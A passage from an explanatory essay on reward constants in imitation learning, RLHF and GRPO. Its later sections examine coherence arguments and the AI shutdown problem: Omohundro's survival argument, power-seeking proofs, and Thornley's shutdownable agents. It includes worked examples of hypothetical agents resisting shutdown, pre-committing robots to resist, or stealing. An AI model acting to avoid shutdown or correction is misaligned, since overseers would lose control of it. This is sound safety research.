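In the example with three places, if the classifier gives the absorbing state a D of 0.5, the expert's route is worth 69.7 and the detour 69.0. Adding a constant to every reward now changes the absorbing state's reward too, so the sign of the formula no longer matters. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. In practice, letting the algorithm learn the absorbing state's value step by step was much more stable than computing the last step's return directly from the formula.

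### Later corrections

Many designers still choose the sign by hand. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) used AIRL's formula to train simulated drivers from recordings of real traffic. An episode ends for a simulated car if it crashes or leaves the road. AIRL's classifier usually recognises simulated driving as simulated, so the average reward is negative, and cars often learn to crash or leave the road as fast as possible. An earlier system had added 5 to every reward to prevent this.

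Konstantinidis and colleagues argue that a fixed constant makes comparisons unfair. A better classifier gives lower rewards, so it leaves the cars with less reason to survive. They replaced the 5 with an offset that they recalculated in every round of training:

offset = target average reward − current average reward.

On one of their two datasets, this reduced the earlier system's collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67%, and the cars followed the real ones about as closely as before. On the other, the collision rate fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the average distance from the real car's final position grew from 8.5 to 9.1 metres.

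The cars' behaviour changed when the researchers varied the target from 1 to 39, although they describe the added constant as encouraging survival while leaving it optimal to match the real drivers. Higher targets generally meant fewer crashes and departures from the road, but past a certain point they also made the driving less realistic. The best compromise was a target of 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other, so the researchers had to tune the zero separately for each.

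Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose new formulas and kept those that produced the best imitations. Writing x for log D − log(1 − D), the winner was

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × [tanh(x) + 1],

where the sigmoid of x is simply D. This reward is always between 0 and 1, so it too favours survival. On the simplified Atari games of MinAtar, it clearly beat the existing formulas. AIRL's formula and log D did badly there, which Chirra and colleagues put down to mostly negative rewards that encouraged agents to end games early.

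The reward's sign can't explain why the new formula also beat −log(1 − D), which is positive too. One difference is that the new formula gives less reward for poor imitation. When x is −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, −log(1 − D) gives 18% of the reward it gives for perfect imitation, while the new formula gives less than 1%. An agent trained with the new formula therefore gains little by surviving unless it also behaves like the expert.

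Robotics researchers in 2026 still use constant rewards of either sign. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks that end when the arm succeeds. Their learned reward is positive for actions like the expert's, negative for other actions in familiar states and 0 in unfamiliar states. They compared it with standard reinforcement learning, which in some tasks gave the arms −1 at every step so that they would finish quickly. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for teaching robots to move like people, adds a positive constant to the reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

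### What episode length gives away

The way an episode ends can reveal the goal to a learning algorithm. In the standard test MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and in CartPole it ends when a pole falls over. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, notes that an algorithm can solve either task by learning one bit, the sign of the reward. Any constant negative reward makes it best to get the car up the hill quickly, and any constant positive reward makes it best to keep the pole up.

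Someone had to know the goal to write these termination rules, and a real task may not come with such a rule. A high score on CartPole is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can learn a goal from demonstrations. An algorithm whose formula happens to have the right sign for a test can beat one with no bias, as when the untrained classifier beat behavioural cloning on Hopper. Even two implementations of the same algorithm may seem to differ in quality for this reason.

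The documentation argues that Kostrikov and colleagues' correction doesn't solve this problem. A classifier that scores the absorbing state can learn whether the expert's episodes end early, which is enough to find the right sign. The correction only lets every algorithm use this information equally well.

The library's developers therefore recommend testing only on episodes of a fixed length, and by default the software won't train GAIL or AIRL on any others. It doesn't check episode length for behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and can't exploit that length. The developers allow for exceptions, such as a task in which a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over, because the ending then reveals only a small part of the task.

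Fixing the episode length also has drawbacks. Chirra and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps for their simulated robots, but not for the MinAtar games, where fixing the length made performance much worse. A fixed-length test also can't detect a wrong constant. The three pairs of rewards inferred for the warehouse robot would all get the same score in such a test, although one pair would make the new robot switch itself off while there were still boxes to carry.

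## What do people's comparisons reveal, and what follows for language models?

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore inferred rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which was better. One program fitted a reward function to the answers while another learned to maximise it. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught the one-legged robot Hopper to do backflips.

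The fitting uses a logistic formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)].

This is the choice rule of a noisily optimal agent with β equal to 1, applied to clips instead of actions. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The program adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

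The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips have 25 steps, adding c to every reward adds 25c to both totals, and no prediction changes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated rewards converge to the true ones, but only up to an added constant, so collecting more comparisons doesn't determine that constant. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to 0 because their data left the reward's position "underdetermined".

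That choice could have determined whether their agents tried to survive, but they had removed all variable-length episodes because an ending gives away information about the task. The developers of the imitation library later recommended fixed-length episodes for the same reason. In the robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, so that it seemed to play one endless game.

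### Clips of different lengths

Suppose we show people the whole of option A, which gives a reward of 3 in one step, and the whole of option B, which gives 1 in each of four steps. Every step also gives an unknown extra reward c. As with a noisy agent, the log odds of preferring B are 1 + 3c, so we can work out c from how often people choose B.

This is correct only if people judge a clip by its summed reward. Someone who judges by the average reward per step compares 3 + c with 1 + c, and c cancels again. The log odds of preferring B are then −2, so we would conclude that c is −1 whatever its true value.

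Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When nothing depends on chance,

regret = V(first state) − [total reward + V(last state)],

where V is a state's value under the best policy. Take a maze with a reward of −1 per step. One clip shows a robot going from 5 steps away from the exit to 3, and another shows it going from 5 steps away to 7. Both totals are −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But the regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting these in the logistic formula, with lower regret counting as better, predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

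Knox and colleagues also compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it stops before the crash. When Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons for a delivery task in a grid world, regret predicted the answers better than total reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines whether people can be influenced to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do.

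If people judge by regret, even clips of equal length contain information about the constant. Changing the maze's reward from −1 to +1 per step would make it best to avoid the exit, so a step through the exit would become a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons by summed reward don't guarantee this when episodes vary in length, and the problem had shown up "dramatically" in their experiments.

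They also show that comparisons by summed reward can reveal too little when people answer without noise. Suppose a safe exit gives 0, and a risky one gives either w or −10 with equal probability. People will rank w first, 0 second and −10 last whether w is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if w is above 10. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a ranking of certain outcomes doesn't reveal how large the gaps between them are. Noisy answers reveal the size of the gaps, as a noisy expert's choices do.

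### Mistaking advantages for rewards

Most algorithms assume that people judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually judge by regret, such an algorithm learns each action's advantage, which is the value of taking that action minus the value of the best one. In the maze, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0, a bump into a wall −1 and a step away −2.

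Exact advantages would be safe to use as rewards because potential-based shaping produces them when each state's potential is its value under the best policy. But an algorithm that learns advantages from clips of equal length may add a constant to all of them. The constant doesn't matter if the agent always takes the action with the highest learned advantage, but it can matter if the agent treats the advantages as rewards and maximises their sum. If the algorithm adds 1.5 to every advantage, the reward for bumping into a wall rises from −1 to 0.5, and a robot that keeps doing it earns 0.5 per step forever.

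Knox and colleagues' remedy is to let clips continue after the episode ends, in an absorbing state where every step has a reward of 0. A three-step clip may then have one step before the end and two after it. A constant added to the rewards before the end counts once in that clip and three times in a clip that doesn't reach an end, so it no longer cancels when the two clips are compared.

They tested this in 30 random grid worlds, using simulated comparisons that followed the regret model. Each clip had three steps with random actions. One version of the data included steps after the episode ended, while the other rejected any clip in which the episode ended before the last step. Including the extra steps brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not to 0, and the effect was stronger with more comparisons.

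The paper is inconsistent about which method the extra steps improved. According to the main text, they had no noticeable effect on agents that took the highest-scoring action, and according to an appendix, agents that summed the scores did poorly without them. But the captions of the performance plots report an improvement for agents that took the highest-scoring action and almost no significant difference for agents that summed the scores. The captions probably swap the two methods, because a constant can't change which action has the highest score.

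A larger experiment used 90 smaller grid worlds. In 60 of them the best policy ended the episode, and in the other 30 it went on forever. Knox and colleagues ran each world with every combination of 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and noisy or noise-free answers, making 1,080 runs in total. In each run, they found the loop (a route that brings the agent back to where it started) with the highest total score. An agent that maximises its summed score will never end the episode if that total is positive, because it can keep repeating the loop, and will always end it if the total is negative.

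Summing should therefore do worse than taking the highest-scoring action when this bias is wrong for the task, and at least as well when it is right. (The paper's table of predictions reverses the methods, which contradicts its explanation and looks like the same swap.) The two methods performed equally in 1,005 runs and differently in 75. Knox and colleagues report that 73 of those differences followed the predicted bias. In the other two runs, both methods performed close to the best possible.

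The prediction came from studying 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used to test it, so the test was not fully independent. The comparisons were also simulated, so we can't tell from the results how often human judgments would produce such a bias. Knox and colleagues don't know what determines the sign of the best loop, and they warn that training frequently introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending, even with the extra steps. Subtracting each state's highest score from all its scores removed the difference between the methods in their tests, but they advise against it because it could change the best policy if people judge by summed reward.

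### Where a language model's reward arrives

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a step, and the model ends its answer by producing a stop token, so T is the length of the answer in tokens. To train a model on human feedback, developers usually ask people to compare whole answers. They then use the logistic formula to fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers.

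In the standard arrangement described by *Back to Basics* (2024), the model receives the score when it produces the stop token. There is no discounting, and the other tokens carry only a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. The score is therefore like a utility for a whole history. As long as every answer ends, adding a constant to the score does not change which behaviour is best, because the constant is added once per answer, whatever its length.

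With a discount factor γ below 1, the constant would count for less in longer answers. If we treat the score as a terminal value that the model receives after T tokens, a constant c adds cγ^T to the return. The table shows what different constants would add for a short and a long answer.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to the score, γ = 1 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
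| Add 2 to the score, γ = 0.999 | 1.81 | 0.74 | Shorter answers |
| Subtract 2 from the score, γ = 0.999 | −1.81 | −0.74 | Longer answers |
| Add 0.002 to every token's reward, γ = 1 | 0.2 | 2 | Longer answers |

The penalty for departing from the original model also grows with the length of the answer, since its expected value at each token is zero or more. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) offset this penalty with a bonus for longer answers. With the bonus, the model consistently wrote longer answers and reasoned better. Training without it worked only in some settings.

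Software can also add a constant to every token's reward. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced a system that OpenAI had trained to summarise Reddit posts. One optional step rescales the rewards of all tokens by subtracting their mean m, dividing by their standard deviation s and adding m back. This turns a reward r into r/s + m(1 − 1/s), where the second term is the same for every token. If summaries have 50 tokens and a score of 4 on the last one, m is 0.08 and s is 0.56. Dividing by s raises the score to 7.14, and the constant subtracts 0.063 from every token's reward. If the program ignores everything after the stop token, adding ten tokens to a summary lowers its total reward by 0.63.

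In a conversation, each reply can count as one step. Knox and colleagues point out that developers train chatbots to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, without adding up scores over the conversation. Their regret model justifies this, because the reply with the highest advantage is the best one. If developers did add up the scores, adding a positive constant to each one would favour longer conversations.

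### A fixed score for unfinished answers

Developers limit answer length to save computing time, so some answers end before the model produces a stop token. Huang and colleagues gave every such answer a fixed score of −1, and suspect that OpenAI did the same. Adding a constant to the other rewards then matters again, because only finished answers receive it.

Suppose a reward model gives finished answers to a question a score of −3, while an unfinished answer gets a fixed −1. The language model then does better by never stopping. If we add more than 2 to all the reward model's scores, finishing becomes better. We can't use people's comparisons to decide whether to do this, because the reward model fits them equally well either way.

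Scores this low occur in practice. For one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues list a finished summary, written by a model before reinforcement learning, that scored −3.4. Even the human-written summary scored −1.7. Both would have earned less than an unfinished summary. The offset also varied between training runs. For their medium-sized reward model, the standard deviation of the average score across four runs was 2.4, while that of scores within a run was typically 1.4.

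Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, which makes −1 worse than the score of a typical finished summary. Their trained models always learned to stop. They also had to avoid another cause of endless answers, which is unrelated to rewards. Many programmers also use the stop token to pad short texts and set the training program to ignore it, so the model never learns to produce the stop token.

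Another solution is to make the fixed score very low. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used −10, so a finished answer that scores −3 is still much better than an unfinished one. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training program, instead recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward model's score for an unfinished answer. Adding a constant to all scores then leaves the gap between finished and unfinished answers unchanged. However, this method relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished answers, which it wasn't trained to score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that such scores can be unpredictable.

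Developers can also treat a length limit as an interruption, as Pardo and colleagues did with time limits for robots. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DAPO, a training method, can leave unfinished answers out of the update so that the model isn't penalised for correct reasoning that the limit cut off. A softer version subtracts a penalty that grows from a safe length up to the limit. With a safe length of 16,000 tokens, a limit of 20,000 and a maximum penalty of 1, each token beyond the safe length adds 0.00025 to the penalty.

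### Longer answers in reasoning training

Developers train models to reason by giving them mathematics problems and rewarding correct final answers. As the company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth may have come from the update rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model.

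DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, an estimate of the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Adding a constant to every answer's reward has no effect, because the average changes by the same amount.

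But GRPO then divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose a group has two correct answers, one short and one long, and two wrong answers, also one short and one long.

| Answer | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, even though the rewards don't depend on length. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's definition doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it is harmless because texts are packed into blocks of a fixed length.

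When only correctness is rewarded, all the advantages are 0 once every answer to a question is correct, and GRPO stops changing the model, whatever the answers' lengths. But if each token added 0.001 to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would get 2 and one of 100 tokens only 1.1, so training would keep lengthening answers that were already correct.

Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by length. They compared it with GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in rewards had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers on five mathematics tests substantially shorter. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight graphics processors, scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME,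 a mathematics competition. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Dr. GRPO omits this division too, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

Other studies attribute much of the growth in output length to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model gets more hard questions wrong, so these questions push it towards longer outputs until it can solve most of them.

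How much this bias matters in GRPO is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect there "not very significant", because the opposing effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and finds it more pronounced in a related method, GSPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that its wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. The bias could explain this, but so could question difficulty, since hard questions take longer to attempt and are easier to get wrong.

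*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones. The differences in accuracy followed the same pattern when it repeated the comparison with Liu and colleagues' correction, so the length bias can't explain them.

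## Can such agents still be described as utility maximisers?

An agent can be a utility maximiser even if adding a constant to every reward would change its behaviour. The argument has three steps:

- the agent has preferences over gambles whose prizes are whole histories;
- those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms;
- so, by their theorem, there is a utility function over histories whose expected value the agent maximises.

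None of these steps involves rewards. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards is a utility maximiser both before and after we add a constant to each reward, but its utility function changes. By the Markov Reward Theorem, we can rescale rewards but not shift them, so it is a mistake to add a fourth step saying that we can shift rewards freely because we can shift utilities freely.

### Can any behaviour be explained this way?

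The theorem applies so widely that it may seem to rule nothing out. This worry comes up in a debate about coherence arguments, which try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), proponents usually argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They claim that advanced systems won't make such choices, and conclude that these systems will maximise expected utility. They often add that the systems will therefore pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

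The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to this last addition. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, his premises are that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So an agent can maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

The first premise is easy to verify with a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the robot always moves as its program dictates, and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises this function, and we can construct a similar function for any other program.

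This works if we assign utilities to whole histories, but it can fail if we assign rewards to individual steps. Suppose a robot is programmed to work for two steps and switch itself off on the third, but to keep working if it is still running after that. If we give it a reward of 1 for each step on which it follows its program, it earns 3 by switching off. If it stays on, it loses the third reward but earns 1 for every further step of work, so it is level after one more step and ahead after two. An agent that maximised these rewards would stay on, unlike the robot we were trying to describe.

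Richard Ngo took up Shah's objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Suppose someone pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If they care only about where they are and how much money they have, their preferences are circular. But if they have preferences over whole histories, they may enjoy round trips. We only observe one history, and there is always a utility function that ranks it highest.

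Requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment would exclude some sensible goals. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book in each of the next thousand years. We can't tell from any single moment whether the author has succeeded. Ngo later doubted that this way of drawing the distinction was useful, but stood by the main argument.

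*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. But *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the same group, argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that pursues its goals inconsistently loses things it cares about, so it has a reason to become more consistent. Another reply is that developers train systems to bring about particular results, rather than training a robot to twitch in one exact sequence, and this training will tend to remove behaviour that wastes money.

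Both replies make assumptions about what agents care about, which the theorem doesn't supply. Shah's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who tries to derive goals from the axioms alone. But utility can still help us predict behaviour. In Russell and Norvig's grid, we could predict that raising the living reward would keep the agent in the grid longer, because we knew what the rewards depended on.

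### Does almost any goal give a reason to survive?

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goals give an agent a reason to protect itself, since it can do little to achieve them once it has stopped running. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) breaks such arguments into three claims: that for a wide range of goals and situations, surviving makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal; that agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to survive; and that they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

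Thorstad objects that agents can have several goals at once. An agent that wants both to make paperclips and to respect people's wishes may have more reason to let people switch it off than to stop them, even though survival would help it make paperclips.

The first claim also assumes that continuing is better than ending. If an agent collects rewards only while it runs, whether that holds depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Suppose a robot can keep a lake clean for four years or switch itself off now. If it gets a reward of 3 for each year it runs, continuing is worth 12 and ending is worth 0. Subtracting 4 from each year's reward makes continuing worth −4, so the robot switches itself off.

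But the goals in Omohundro's argument usually concern the world, which continues after the agent stops. Suppose the robot's utility instead counts each of the next ten years as 3 if the lake is clean and 1 if it is dirty, whether or not the robot is running. If the lake is clean only while the robot runs, running for four years is worth 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18 and stopping now is worth 10. Subtracting 4 from every year lowers both totals by 40, so running is still better.

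| | Run for four years | Stop now | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for years of running | 12 | 0 | Run |
| Subtract 4 from each of those years | −4 | 0 | Stop |
| Utility over ten years of the world | 18 | 10 | Run |
| Subtract 4 from each of those years | −22 | −30 | Run |

This is the strongest reply to the claim that survival depends on an arbitrary constant. The world's history is equally long whether or not the agent survives, so a constant added to every year cancels when we compare outcomes. We can also see this as the earlier correction to the terminal value, because the years after the robot stops are its absorbing state and now receive the constant too.

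An agent of this kind has a reason to survive only if the world would go better with it than without it. If the robot's owners would replace it with a newer one that could keep the lake clean for six years, stopping now would be worth 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22, and the robot would prefer to stop. The constant matters again if the agent can affect how many years count, for example if its utility includes only years in which there are still people.

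Attempts to prove that agents will avoid shutdown differ in the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or a state in which it stays shut down forever. Agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid the shutdown state because it leaves them no further options. If the agent keeps collecting a reward in that state, adding c to every reward raises every policy's average by c and does not change which policies are best.

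Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's proof in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) is more sensitive to the constant. They compare a shutdown state, whose reward the agent collects once, with a state it can keep revisiting. They show that if shutdown is best, swapping the two states' rewards makes revisiting best. Suppose the discounted visits to the second state add up to 2. The table leaves out the discount for the first step, which is the same for both options.

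| Reward for shutdown | Reward per visit | Value of shutdown | Value of revisiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| −5 | −8 | −5 | −16 |
| −8 | −5 | −8 | −10 |

The second row swaps the rewards in the first, which makes revisiting better. The last two rows are the same pairs with 10 subtracted from each reward, and shutdown is better before and after the swap. The proof needs positive rewards. If both rewards are negative, swapping any pair that favours revisiting instead produces one that favours shutdown.

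To conclude that agents will probably avoid shutdown in new situations, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad considers this implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

### An exact tie

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) approaches the question through preferences instead of rewards. Suppose an agent can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. Thornley proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the agent will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. We can be sure that it will do neither only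 if the two outcomes are exactly equally good for it. For an agent that collects rewards only while running, they are equally good at the zero point, and adding any nonzero constant to its rewards makes one better than the other.

One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about what follows from its choice, and not about whether it interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this condition is much less plausible once someone has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still prefer to drop it when its owner says so. A request also gives the agent evidence that continuing would be harmful. But Thorstad's reply depends on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley wants a safeguard that would work even if the agent doesn't care.

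### Preferences only between equal lengths

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) avoids the need for an exact tie by giving up completeness. It proposes training agents that have preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips must have a higher utility than plain mint. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap,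 which differs from indifference because adding the chips would have broken the tie if the person had been indifferent.

The agents Thornley proposes have no preference between histories of different lengths, however much we improve one of them. Among histories of any one length, their preferences can still satisfy the four axioms, so we can describe them with a separate utility function for each length. Adding c to every reward adds c to the utility of every one-step history, 2c to that of every two-step history and so on. Every utility within a given length changes by the same amount, so the agent's preferences stay the same. This also holds with discounting, because the amount added still depends only on length. Such an agent has no preference between options A and B, which last one and four steps, whatever constant we add.

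*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also drops completeness to deal with shutdown. It splits each of the agent's acts into a decision about shutdown and everything else, and requires that preferences about one not depend on preferences about the other.

### Choosing when the length is uncertain

An agent that picked at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use as a safeguard. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length at least a small probability, so its options are gambles over the same set of lengths, and it can prefer one gamble to another.

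In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown, or spend some of its resources resisting.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for one step | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of running for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at either length, so resisting would mean giving up a paperclip to make one length more likely than the other, although the agent has no preference between them. Thornley compares this to bribing an ice cream seller to bias a wheel that picks your flavour when you have no preference between flavours.

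Adding c to the reward for each step the agent runs changes the expected totals to 1.2 + 1.1c for allowing shutdown and 1.8 + 1.9c for not allowing it. An ordinary maximiser would therefore switch to allowing shutdown once c fell below −0.75, whereas Thornley's agent allows it for any value of c.

Often neither option is better at every length. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the second step if it is still running. The first option is better if it runs for one step, and the second if it runs for two. With a few more assumptions, Thornley shows that the agent will choose the option with the highest

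u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …,

where X₁ is what option X yields if the agent runs for one step, X₂ is what it yields if the agent runs for two, and so on. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Adding c for every step of running adds c + 2c to both scores.

The true probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in this formula. Designers can give some lengths more weight by training the agent to count a dollar for more at those lengths, but the agent's choices don't affect the weights. Thornley's agents therefore act like ordinary utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect how long they will run, though they needn't believe this themselves. We saw earlier that adding a constant to every reward is harmless for agents that really can't affect their lifetimes.

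These agents can still protect themselves in other ways, because length means the time until the shutdown signal arrives. Suppose a robot will receive the signal at step 5 and can collect a reward of 1 at each of the four steps before it. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of collecting all 4 and a 50% chance of being wrecked at once, so it earns 2 on average. If it waits one step for the cars to pass, it earns 3. The signal arrives at step 5 either way, so both choices have the same length and the robot waits for the higher reward.

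### Are such agents exploitable?

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is another money pump. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they start with the egg and the dollar, swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, they have lost a dollar.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that no preference forces this person to make either swap. They can avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they had given up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album. If an agent knows what trades are coming, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against a preference.

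The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its past, which violates memorylessness. Some philosophers consider such dependence irrational. Thornley replies that this doesn't matter to an engineer, who only needs to know whether they can build an agent that sticks to its plans.

One commenter objected to the post's title. They said the same reasoning would imply that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because those theorems also rely on assumptions that may be false in practice. Thornley replied that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated this supposed requirement more precisely and proved that it does not hold in general.

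### Other objections to same-length preferences

These agents also violate independence. Suppose plan X has an 80% chance of ending after one step and plan Y has a 20% chance, and otherwise each lasts two steps. Both earn $1 if they end after one step, but over two steps X earns $6 in total and Y earns $5, so the agent prefers X. Now suppose a coin is tossed first. On heads the agent follows its plan, and on tails it runs for two steps and earns $1. The average earnings of a two-step life are then $1.83 with X and $2.78 with Y, because with Y a larger share of two-step lives come from heads, where they earn more. The agent now prefers Y, even though both plans have the same result on tails.

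Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't give such an agent a utility function over all gambles. The agent maximises a sum of utilities, one for each length, but the sum is not an expected utility.

A further, practical problem is that before the toss, the agent would like to commit itself to Y, the plan with less chance of early shutdown, although it would choose X after seeing heads. Thornley describes an agent that builds a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. The reply is that such commitments use up resources. In this example, a cost of more than about $0.47 would deter the agent, if a dollar counts equally at both lengths.

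The agent may also treat survival as evidence. Suppose that resisting and surviving would show the paperclip agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in a two-step life. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. This argument is plausible but not a proof, since it depends on what the agent believes about its own strength.

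Thornley concedes that the agents can be reckless. Suppose honest work earns $1 and gives a 99% chance of a second step worth $100, while theft earns $2 and gives a 1% chance of that step. The expected earnings are $100 for work and $3 for theft. But theft earns a dollar more whether the agent runs for one step or two, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

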